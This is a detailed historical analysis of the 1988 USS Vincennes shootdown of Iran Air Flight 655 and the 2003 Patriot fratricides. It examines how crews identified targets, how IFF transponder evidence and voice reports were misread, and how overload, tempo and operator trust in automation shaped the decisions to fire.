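# The USS Vincennes shootdown and the 2003 Patriot fratricides: information overload, automation and operator trust

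## How do Aegis and Patriot crews decide what to shoot at?

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time, and its crew mistook the climbing airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. In the opening weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, US Army batteries of the Patriot air and missile defense system destroyed two friendly aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The military calls an attack on friendly forces fratricide, so the term applies to the Patriot shootdowns but not to the airliner.

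In both the Vincennes shootdown and the 2003 Patriot fratricides, trained crews working through computers, with minutes or less to act, fired at something that was not what they thought it was. The computers on the Vincennes held correct data about the airliner's climb, but members of the crew misreported it. In 2003, the Patriot computers produced wrong labels and the crews accepted them. Whether too much information in too little time explains both cases depends on whether a person or a computer carried out each step between the radar echo and the launch.

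### From radar echo to launch

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, and Patriot both take a crew through the same steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide and fire.

A radar detects an object when the object's echo is strong enough to register. The radar on the Vincennes picked up Flight 655 just after takeoff, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. The computers then join successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one object, with a number, position, speed and altitude. Flight 655 was track 4131 for most of its seven minutes in the air.

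Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a missile, and identification determines whose it is. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, places both at the start of Patriot's decision cycle. According to Hawley, the radar detects and classifies the object, and the crew adds outside information and context. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with air and missile defense systems.

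The decision to fire then depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may shoot. The fullest source for the Gulf in 1988 is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. It quotes a rule that ships must positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft shows hostile intent or commits a hostile act. Under a separate order, ships labeled every air track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A captain who judged such a track to be threatening could therefore use the exception to fire within the rules, even if nobody had established what kind of aircraft it was.

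Firing a missile takes several people. On the Vincennes, the captain turned a key. The anti-air warfare coordinator selected the Standard missile, and the missile system supervisor obtained a radar beam to illuminate the target, confirmed the order aloud and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". The first missile launched 17 seconds after the captain turned the key and struck 21 seconds later. According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight.

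### Aegis on the Vincennes

The SPY-1A radar gave Aegis long range and let it follow many targets at once. The radar fed the command-and-decision computers, which combined its echoes with replies from aircraft transponders and tracks that other ships sent over a data link. The computers also applied preset rules, and one in force on 3 July would have labeled an unknown track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Flight 655 was flying below 14,000 feet at about 380 knots, far too low and slow for that rule to apply.

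Aegis tracked aircraft, but crew members identified their type. The label "F-14" appeared on the Vincennes's displays because a crew member attached it. The radar operators could not tell the size of a contact, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

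The crew worked in the combat information center (CIC), the darkened room where a warship's officers follow the battle and fire its weapons. Each console had a small numerical display called the character read-out. When an operator selected a track, the display showed its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, bearing and range, along with any transponder replies that the computers had matched to it. A separate box, the remote control indicator, showed replies that the computers had not always matched to a track. Four large screens at the front of the room, each 42 inches square, showed a flat map of the area with symbols for the tracks, lines for their course and speed, and tags of up to 24 characters.

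The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a console, then tell anyone watching the large screens. Fogarty's team judged altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft over narrow waters meant no harm.

The crew therefore passed much of the air picture by voice. An internal circuit, net 15, was meant for the captain and the officers who coordinated each kind of warfare, but other stations could plug into it, and on 3 July many did. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes the effect as static, garbled speech and low volume, with the crew shifting back and forth between nets 15 and 16.

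Captain Will Rogers sat between two advisers. On his right the tactical action officer ran the fight against the boats. On his left sat an officer with the call sign "Golf Whiskey", who ran the air picture for the ship and reported by radio to the admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf. Only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. Golf Whiskey drew on a group of consoles that the crew called "air alley", home to three posts:

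- the anti-air warfare coordinator, who carried out the steps of an air engagement;
- the tactical information coordinator, who kept the track picture and passed it on;
- the identification supervisor, who queried transponders and attached identities.

Rogers used command by negation, the Navy's term for letting subordinates act on their own judgment unless the captain stops them. He did not normally use his own read-out because he considered his operators better trained to read it. Most of what he knew about an aircraft therefore reached him through at least one other person, and often two.

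### A Patriot battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers, and an engagement control station, the cabin where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several such stations, and an officer there, the tactical director, passes orders to the batteries. An Air Force controlling authority above the battalion grants permission to engage. In 2003 a battery could still fire in self-defense without that permission, for example at an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions like the battery's own.

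A Patriot crew is much smaller than a cruiser's. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that draws on field manuals and press interviews, lists two main posts. The tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Their round display shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. If the crew doubt a track's label, they can call up its flight history.

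By Bertuccelli's rough estimates, detection takes about 20 seconds; checking the launch, the predicted impact point and the identity takes 10 to 60; and choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, compared with three to seven minutes for the entire flight of an Iraqi missile.

A Patriot may face aircraft, drones, cruise missiles, anti-radiation missiles and tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range class that includes the Scud. Its software assigns each track to a class, which is the largest difference from Aegis as the Navy used it in 1988. The sailors in air alley had to work out what an object was from its position, speed and altitude, whereas a Patriot crew starts with the software's classification and has to decide whether to believe it.

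How much that answer matters depends on a switch with two settings.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The system holds fire | The system fires |
| What the operator must do | Authorize the engagement | Stop an engagement that looks wrong |
| Other names for this kind of control | In-the-loop control; management by consent | On-the-loop or supervisory control; management by exception |
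| Main cost | Time | Human checking |

The Army used automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to authorize every step. Even in automatic mode, the system cannot fire while all the launchers are on standby, but once one of them returns to ready status, the system can fire without any further order.

### What a transponder reply proves

Both crews rely on IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code in one of several modes. The Navy's 1988 papers number the modes in Roman numerals, so Mode 2 appears as Mode II. The table below lists each mode's use according to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, an online engineering reference, and the right-hand column adds what Fogarty's team established about the Gulf.

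| Mode | Use | What a reply proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unencrypted military mode that ships use to track aircraft and other ships | Little; Iranian military aircraft used it too |
| 2 | Unencrypted military mode, used for instrument approaches to aircraft carriers | That a military transponder answered, though not that it was on the aircraft in question |
| 3 | Air traffic control, civil and military | Almost nothing, since every aircraft can send it |
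| C | Altitude | The height that the aircraft's own equipment reports |
| 4 | Encrypted military mode | That the aircraft is friendly |

Mode 2 mattered in the Gulf because US intelligence had linked one code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s, and because Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could transmit in that mode. A Mode 2 reply from track 4131 would therefore have been real evidence of a warplane, but a person or a computer still has to match each reply to the right aircraft. A Mode 3 reply could not rule out a warplane. Flight 655 sent a steady Mode 3 code throughout, as an airliner should, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3 too and flew along commercial routes.

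Only Mode 4 is decisive, and only for confirming that an aircraft is friendly. According to an Asia Times report on Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, IFF can positively identify friends but not enemies. A Patriot crew could in principle have used Mode 4 to clear a British or American jet. No reply in any mode could have cleared an Iranian airliner in the same way, since Iran Air did not carry American codes. Mode 5 has the same limitation, though it changes its code every few seconds, while Mode 4 changed once a day. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists Patriot and Aegis warships among Mode 5's users.

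A missing IFF reply is harder to interpret than a reply. The aircraft may be hostile, like the Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships on 18 April 1988 and sent no IFF signals all day. The equipment may have failed. Thomas Fowler, an Air Force official responsible for combat identification, told the Los Angeles Times, for *Beyond Visual Range*, that the equipment then in service did not always work when it was needed. Or a friendly pilot may have switched off the transponder to avoid giving away a position. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) therefore reports a working rule that a pilot needs both the lack of a friendly reply and some positive sign that the target is hostile before firing. Patriot crews also have to identify missiles, which have no transponders, so this test alone cannot distinguish a missile from a friendly jet whose Mode 4 has failed.

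Radio warnings have the same weakness. Fogarty's team noted that a ship cannot know whether an aircraft has heard a warning unless the aircraft answers or turns away. The team thought the crew of Flight 655 were probably not listening to the distress frequency, because they were busy with their climb and with two air traffic control centers.

That leaves indirect evidence, such as flight schedules, air corridors, radar emissions and place of origin. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy airplane from takeoff. This works well when only warplanes use the airfield, but both fighters and airliners used Bandar Abbas. Air corridors were no more helpful, because 18 commercial routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable water, and an attacker could fly along one.

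### Overload, tempo and trust

Information overload occurs when more information arrives than a person or team can check and combine in the time available. A captain who has to follow a gun battle, a jammed gun, an Iranian patrol plane and an unidentified track, all within four minutes, is overloaded even if he could manage any one of them separately.

Tempo is the speed at which events force decisions. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, counted seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection of Flight 655 and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and in Crist's view he had less than one minute to decide. Overload and fast tempo often occur together, but they are separate problems. A Patriot crew with one ballistic missile on an otherwise empty screen has very little to read but almost no time to decide.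 Better displays can reduce overload but do much less to give crews more time. Crowe conceded that Aegis could not lengthen the captain's decision time so close to an airfield.

Supervisory control means monitoring an automated process and intervening only when needed, as an airline pilot does with the autopilot on. A Patriot crew supervises live missiles in the same way when the system is in automatic mode. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this work because they must pay attention for long periods to a process that rarely goes wrong, then suddenly make a well-informed intervention.

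Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system's output, such as failing to check the output or look for contrary evidence. A driver shows it by following a navigation device past a "road closed" sign. A Patriot operator would show it by accepting the label "missile" without calling up the track's flight history when there was time to do so. Hawley prefers the term "automation misuse" for this kind of over-reliance. Acting on a wrong label counts as either only if the crew had something to check the label against and time to check it.

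## What happened aboard the Vincennes on 3 July 1988?

### The Gulf before the shootdown

The Vincennes reached the Persian Gulf in the eighth year of the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq had begun attacking ships in 1984 to cut Iran's oil income, and Iran had responded by attacking tankers too. The United States entered this "tanker war" in 1987, when its navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that sailed under the American flag. On 17 May 1987 the Iraqi air force attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The US Department of Defense's investigation report lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons Captain Rogers decided to fire.

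On 18 April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged the USS Samuel B. Roberts, US forces attacked two Iranian offshore oil facilities and sank or badly damaged three Iranian warships. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas that day. One ignored warnings and kept approaching, and the USS Wainwright damaged it with a missile. Most of the fighting took place in the same waters as the events of 3 July.

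On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, to Bandar Abbas. F-14s flew patrols from there every day through 2 July, when the USS Halsey had to warn one away. US intelligence had no record of an F-14 bombing a ship, but it had told crews that Iran could modify the aircraft to do so. The task force told its ships to expect Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, and intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

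Crews had much less information about civilian traffic. The task force first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center alone, yet US ships rarely had reason to speak to an airliner. Of the 150 challenges they issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. A sailor who challenged an aircraft could therefore expect it to be military.

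The Vincennes had left San Diego on 25 April, five days after receiving its orders, and had missed two of the exercises that ships normally completed before a Gulf deployment. The crew did train off the Philippines, where they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other military and civilian traffic. They relied mainly on Mode 4, which could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter. The ship had never been in combat before 3 July.

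### The gun battle

At about 0330Z (Greenwich Mean Time), the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. They soon counted 13 boats in three groups, and reported machine guns and rocket launchers. At 0412Z the surface warfare commander in Bahrain sent the Vincennes north to investigate, and the ship's helicopter went ahead to watch the boats. At 0615Z the helicopter's crew reported that one group had fired on them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Rogers took control of the Montgomery and headed for the boats at high speed.

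At 0639Z, Rogers asked for permission to fire. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, first asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and Rogers answered that they were closing on his ships. Permission came at 0641Z, and both ships opened fire at about 0643Z.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the boats were. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* puts their turn toward the cruiser at 0642Z, after Rogers had permission to fire and when his ship was already in Iranian waters. It also describes a video filmed from the cruiser's bridge that shows Iranian rounds landing hundreds of yards short of the ship, 45 seconds after the Vincennes began shooting. But sailors on deck told Fogarty's team that they had seen small-arms fire, and a repair party near the bow heard what might have been bullets hitting the ship. These accounts may describe different moments,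 since the fight lasted 20 minutes. The officers below decks could not check for themselves. They heard gunfire and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, received reports of bullets pinging off the hull.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The surviving evidence for the air engagement consists of computer data, radio tapes and the crew's memories. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies, and the buttons that operators pressed at most consoles. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, recovered nearly all of this data, but they could not reconstruct what the captain and his two advisers did at their consoles. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, that the ship taped its radio circuits but not its internal ones.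 Accounts of what crew members told each other therefore rely on memory, and some of the times in the right-hand column below are the investigators' estimates.

| Time (Z) | What the ship's tapes recorded | What the crew said or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | First radar contact at 47 nautical miles and 900 feet, over the runway at Bandar Abbas. Mode 3 code 6760, the only code the computers ever hold for this aircraft. | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy". Several men later remember a report of F-14s from the ship's signals intelligence room. The operator there denies making one. |
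| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots. | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable. The crew also challenge an Iranian patrol plane, whose pilot says he will stay away. |
| 0649 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet and 303 knots, according to the first radio warning. | The anti-air warfare coordinator orders warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots. | The identification supervisor reports a Mode 2 reply and a possible F-14. Another crew member tags the track "F-14" on the large screen. Golf Whiskey reports an inbound F-14 to the admiral. |
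| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots. | Golf Whiskey says the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The admiral agrees but wants a warning first. An officer jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge. |
| 0652 | 25 miles, 8,400 feet; then 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots. | Rogers decides not to fire at 20 miles. The coordinator gets permission to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar. Some of the crew later remember it losing altitude from about this point. |
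| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots; then 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots. | The frigate USS Sides sends the last warning on the civilian frequency. The tactical information coordinator calls out updates in every gap on net 15. After 0653:45 he reports falling altitude. |
| 0654:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots, still climbing. | Rogers turns the firing key, believing that an F-14 is descending toward his ship. |
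| 0654:22 | First missile leaves the ship. 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots. | An operator is about to send another warning when he hears the launch. |
| 0654:43 | First missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet. | Several operators remember an altitude of 7,000 to 7,800 feet. |

Rogers was correctly told that the aircraft was approaching, speeding up and not answering the radio. But its speed fitted both an Airbus A300, which normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s, which patrolled at 350 to 400. He was also wrongly told that the aircraft was transmitting a military transponder code and descending.

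Golf Whiskey also told Rogers that the aircraft had veered off its route into an attack profile. The tapes give little support for this. Every course they recorded between 0648Z and the launch was between 202 and 211 degrees, and the aircraft never left its 20-mile-wide airway. It was 3.4 miles west of the centerline when the missile struck. The large screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed the airway as a single line, without its width.

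Rogers also believed that the aircraft was on a constant bearing, the classic sign of a collision course. The bearing from the ship did stay at 024 or 025 degrees until 0651Z, but it had shifted to 018 by the time the aircraft was 16 miles away and to 010 by missile launch. The cruiser's own turns may have caused some of that change, but an aircraft whose bearing changes this way is on course to pass to one side.

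The crew's radio warnings contained accurate figures almost to the end. They gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and the last three matched the figures in the ship's computers. Somebody in the room was therefore reading a climbing altitude aloud at least until the aircraft was 20 miles away. But one warning was addressed to an "Iranian fighter" and another to an "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot would have had no reason to think either was meant for him. The Navy's later report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, found only one transmission that the pilot could not have mistaken for a call to somebody else. The Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

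Rogers held back once, when Golf Whiskey asked to engage at 20 miles, the distance the ship had announced. He waited because his electronic sensors had picked up no fighter radar. He knew this was weak evidence, since an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The captain of the Sides had also noticed the lack of fighter radar and judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

### What else needed attention

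While the aircraft approached, the crew were also dealing with:

- **The gunboats.** Rogers considered them the most immediate danger and kept his own display on them. Two of the four large screens showed a range of only eight miles, suitable for boats but far too short for an aircraft at 20.
- **A jammed gun.** At 0650Z a round stuck in one of the ship's two five-inch guns, and the crew could not fire it.
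- **A violent turn.** To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer ordered 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the CIC, and the lights in the large screens flickered. The Los Angeles Times gives the ship's heel as 32 degrees.
- **The helicopter.** It had already come under fire, and the crew had to keep track of it.
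- **An Iranian P-3 patrol plane.** It was about 62 miles to the west at 0647Z and later turned toward the ship. Golf Whiskey thought it might be passing the cruiser's position to an attacker.
- **Two other warships.** Rogers had controlled the Montgomery since 0620Z. At about 0650Z the surface warfare commander told him to take control of the Sides too.
- **American aircraft.** The carrier USS Forrestal launched an F-14 and a radar plane at 0647Z, the minute in which Flight 655 took off, and Rogers was preparing to direct US combat aircraft if they came into the area.
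- **The voice circuits.** Net 15 was so crowded that operators had trouble getting information across, and they did not always use the standard procedure for saying whom they were calling.

Golf Whiskey had an especially heavy workload because he had to report the gun battle to the admiral while managing the air picture. Fogarty's team concluded that these combined duties made him less able to judge the track for himself.

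Even with more time, the ship would have had no quick way to ask air traffic controllers about the aircraft. Each US ship in the Gulf had only one VHF radio, tuned to the civilian distress frequency, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour.

Between 0650Z and 0652Z, the gun jammed, the ship heeled over, Rogers received orders to control another frigate, the label "F-14" appeared on the large screen, and the officer gave his warning about a commercial aircraft. Rogers remembered hearing and acknowledging the warning, but nobody in the CIC openly disputed the F-14 label afterward. The timing makes it plausible that overload kept the warning from going further. Roberts, though, cautions against inferring causes from timelines, because one event can precede another without being related to it.

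### Twenty-eight ineffective button presses

The clearest recorded sign of strain is in the console button data. The missile system supervisor could obtain a radar beam only after the anti-air warfare coordinator authorized the engagement and chose the weapon.

During 0652Z, the supervisor pressed "request radiation assign" before the coordinator had given authorization, so the system rejected the request. He pressed the button a total of 23 times in about two minutes, without effect.

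The coordinator was meanwhile stuck one step earlier in the sequence. The system prompted him to "select weapon", which meant pressing the button marked "Standard missile". He pressed "engage" instead and got the same prompt again. He then pressed "assign" once and "engage" three more times, for a total of five wrong answers. At 0654:08, three seconds after Rogers had turned the key, he pressed the right button. The supervisor's next request went through, and the missile launched 14 seconds later.

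Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* repeated a Washington Post report that agitated crew members had fumbled the firing sequence. The tapes confirm the fumbling but do not show its cause. The volume of information from the surface battle is a poor explanation for the coordinator's mistakes, because he was not directing the fight with the boats. Inexperience is a better explanation, since General Crist described him as an inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Stress may also have contributed, but button records cannot distinguish its effects from those of inexperience.

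The errors probably cost little time, because all 28 presses came before Rogers turned the key at 0654:05.

### How fast the aircraft closed

At 380 knots, an aircraft covers about 6.3 nautical miles a minute, so it takes about 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles away to 10. This is consistent with the tapes, which show that Flight 655 passed the 20-mile mark during 0652Z and was 10 miles away at 0654:22.

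Ten miles mattered to Rogers because he believed his defensive missiles were less likely to hit a target inside that range. He also had to consider Iran's Maverick missiles, which had a range of up to 13 miles. If the aircraft had been an F-14 carrying Mavericks, it would already have been close enough to fire when he turned the key.

The missile hit 38 seconds after he turned the key, and the aircraft flew about four miles in that time. To hit it at 10 miles, he would have had to turn the key when it was 14 miles away. That would have left him only 57 of the 95 seconds to decide after the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark, which is close to Crist's estimate of less than a minute.

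Fogarty's team estimated that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers's first awareness of a possible threat and his decision to fire. Counting back from the turn of the key puts that first awareness at roughly 0650:25Z, when the aircraft was a little more than 30 miles away and the F-14 report was going around the CIC. According to Crist, the first thing Golf Whiskey told Rogers about the aircraft was that it was an inbound F-14. Rogers therefore heard it called a fighter almost as soon as he knew of it. The false report that it was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

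### The first reports

The aircraft fell into the sea about 6.5 miles east of Hengham Island. At 0719Z the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and eight minutes later the task force reported a confirmed kill. By 1445Z the task force was calling the target a "probable F-14" and noting that Iran Air Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. The ship's written report at 1630Z still described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and sending a military code.

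These errors soon reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral Crowe at first described a plane that was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. Dahlgren received the ship's tapes on 6 July, and its analysts sent their first results two days later.

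## Why did the crew report a descending F-14?

The crew's two mistakes about Flight 655 had separate causes. They began to think it was an F-14 because of a transponder reply that probably came from a different aircraft. Why they thought it was descending is harder to explain, because the ship's tapes show it climbing continuously, yet several men remembered it descending.

### The military code

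At about 0650Z the identification supervisor reported a Mode 2 reply with code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He said he had read it on his remote control indicator, which showed replies only from a chosen patch of sky called the range gate. When he selected ("hooked") an aircraft's symbol, the gate moved to the aircraft's position at that moment. It did not follow the aircraft after that, so he had to move it by hand.

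The US Department of Defense investigation found that the supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew about five miles toward the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. Any military aircraft parked there with its transponder on could have answered the ship's query. US intelligence believed Iran had at least one F-14, about six F-4s and a C-130 transport at Bandar Abbas that day.

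A ship more than 40 miles away would not normally pick up signals from an aircraft on the ground, because the curve of the earth blocks them. But layers of air over a warm sea can trap radio waves and carry them past the horizon, an effect called ducting. Analysts at the Joint Electronic Warfare Center in San Antonio studied the ship's weather readings and concluded that it was inside a strong duct about 485 feet deep, with a shallower one at the sea surface. Both would have greatly extended the range of its IFF equipment. A fault in the ship's antenna is a second, weaker possible explanation. A routine check that July showed that one of the antenna's 16 phase shifters, the parts that steer the beam, had no output. The investigators thought the fault insignificant but said it might have let in occasional replies from outside the main beam.

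Nobody established which aircraft sent the reply. Fogarty's team also wondered whether operators had mistaken Mode 1, code 11, which the C-130 was sending, for Mode 2, code 1100. The C-130 took off at about the time the missiles were launched, so this mistake could explain only late sightings, unless its crew had switched on the transponder several minutes before takeoff.

The range-gate explanation also doesn't fit the timing exactly. The 90 seconds would have ended by about 0649Z, but the investigators placed the supervisor's report about a minute later. He remembered the aircraft being at 9,000 feet when he saw the code, and it did not reach that height until 0652Z. The gap may not be real, since the times of spoken reports are estimates. The tapes show where the supervisor had left the gate, but only the crew's testimony supports the Mode 2 reply.

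The main computers were meanwhile querying every nearby track in Modes 1, 2, 3 and C once a minute. For Flight 655 they had recorded only the civil Mode 3 code, 6760. The tactical information coordinator, who maintained the picture of nearby tracks, made his own check after hearing the supervisor's report and got only a Mode 3 reply. He still told other ships that the aircraft was an F-14. Iranian warplanes also used Mode 3, so his check did not disprove the report, but it should have reduced confidence in it.

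Other men later said they had seen the Mode 2 code too, but their memories are poor confirmation. The air control supervisor and the identification supervisor both remembered it alongside Mode 3 code 6675, which the aircraft never sent. If each had read the Mode 3 code from his display and later misremembered it, they would probably have come up with different wrong numbers. More likely, one got 6675 from the other, or both got it from the ship's written report, which gave the same number.

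Several of the men who heard the supervisor's report were also expecting an F-14, because they believed the signals intelligence room had already warned of F-14s. However, one remembered a "possible F-4", and the operator in that room denied reporting an F-14. Fogarty's team thought the warning had probably come from there. General Crist considered the source of the warning secondary, because he thought the crew got its authoritative identification from the identification supervisor's report.

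### What the men remembered about altitude

Two independent instruments measured the airliner's climb. The ship's radar tracked it up to 13,500 feet, and the aircraft's altimeter, which reported through Mode C, gave 12,900 feet about two seconds before the missile hit. The flight plan did not call for an early descent. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the pilot was to climb to 14,000 feet, cruise briefly and then descend gradually into Dubai.

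The table compares some of the crew's recollections with the tapes.

| Who remembered it | Distance from the ship | Altitude remembered | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on the military distress frequency | 25 miles | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 miles | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| Tactical information coordinator | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | About 11,000 feet |
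| Air control supervisor | 15 miles | 7,700 feet | About 11,000 feet |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10 miles | 10,000 feet, falling | 12,950 feet |
| Operator on the military distress frequency | 10 miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Missile system supervisor | 6 miles, at impact | 7,000 feet | 13,500 feet (impact was at 8 miles) |

Most of the crew's memories of the early part of the encounter are roughly right, and the large errors are mainly about the last minute. This agrees with Fogarty's finding that the altitudes passed to Rogers on net 15 were correct until about 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

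### Range mistaken for altitude

Fogarty's team suggested that the tactical information coordinator had mixed up range and altitude. He might have misread his display or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

His own testimony fits well with the idea that he read the range as altitude in thousands of feet. He remembered the altitude staying at 11,000 feet while the aircraft closed from 15 miles to 11. After that he gave an update every mile, and he remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. That misreading would have produced reports of 11,000 feet at 11 miles and 10,000 feet at 10 miles, which matches Crist's description of the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile.

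The distances he gave cannot all be right, though. He testified that he first reported a falling altitude when the aircraft was 11 miles away, but according to the tapes, it did not come that close until a few seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. The investigators placed that first report 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

A mix-up of range and altitude also doesn't explain why so many men remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, because the aircraft was never closer than eight miles before the missile hit it.

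### A figure from after the impact

The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea. The tapes show it at 10,500 feet at 0655:04Z, 8,300 feet ten seconds later and 6,500 feet ten seconds after that. Fogarty's team calculated that, 33 seconds after the missile struck, the airliner was at 7,800 feet, and concluded that the air control supervisor remembered this figure.

The crew members who remembered a descending aircraft had probably seen real altitude readings on their displays and later placed them half a minute too early. The air control supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, and two other men remembered 7,000 feet at the same range. The missile hit the plane at eight miles, so at six miles it was already falling wreckage.

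The two explanations, that the coordinator confused range with altitude before the launch and that others remembered a figure from after the impact, together account for most of the altitude evidence. They don't explain the speeds that crew members remembered. The identification supervisor remembered 445 knots and the operator on the civilian distress frequency remembered 450, but the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missile hit.

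### The two lives of track 4474

Captain Rogers later argued that somebody had looked up the wrong aircraft. He presented this explanation to students at the Naval Postgraduate School in 1990. Dotterway interviewed him about it for her thesis and tested it against the investigation's data.

Each ship on the data link took track numbers from its own block. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while the frigate Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. At about 0648Z the computers on the Vincennes merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Nothing alerted the operators to the change.

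According to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack plane over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. The British warship HMS Manchester joined the link at about 0651Z and passed that track to the Vincennes. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" In his account, an unidentified operator typed the four digits into a keypad instead of hooking the symbol on the screen. The answer described the A-6, which was at 12,000 feet and descending, with a speed of 459 knots.

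The tapes back up part of this. They show that track 4474 was selected on one console for five seconds during 0652Z. That track was 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Its speed is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two men remembered. Its altitude is close to the 12,000 feet that the operator on the military distress frequency remembered seeing when the aircraft was 25 miles away, though the airliner was then at only 8,400 feet. He also said he had reported a falling altitude on a different circuit, net 12, when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away. None of the other explanations accounts for these details.

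Dotterway argued that eight men had probably been reading the A-6's data. She plotted 18 recollections of the aircraft's altitude against time and found a loose downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would mean that every point lay on a straight descending line. She then removed two recollections that seemed out of place and seven that were close to the altitudes on the tapes. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84, which rose to −0.90 when she added the five-second reading of track 4474.

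These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. Once she had removed most of the memories that agreed with a climb, the rest were bound to look more like a descent. Memories of the wreck's altitude would produce the same pattern. One recollection she removed, the coordinator's 10,000 feet at 10 miles, is the best single piece of evidence that he had confused range with altitude.

The timing is a more serious problem. Track 4474 disappeared from the system no later than about 0653:45Z, 40 seconds after the console selected it. On net 15, the coordinator began reporting a descent at about that time and continued until the launch, so he could not have been reading the A-6's altitude. He also remembered noticing the change of number to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he was unlikely to have looked up the old number.

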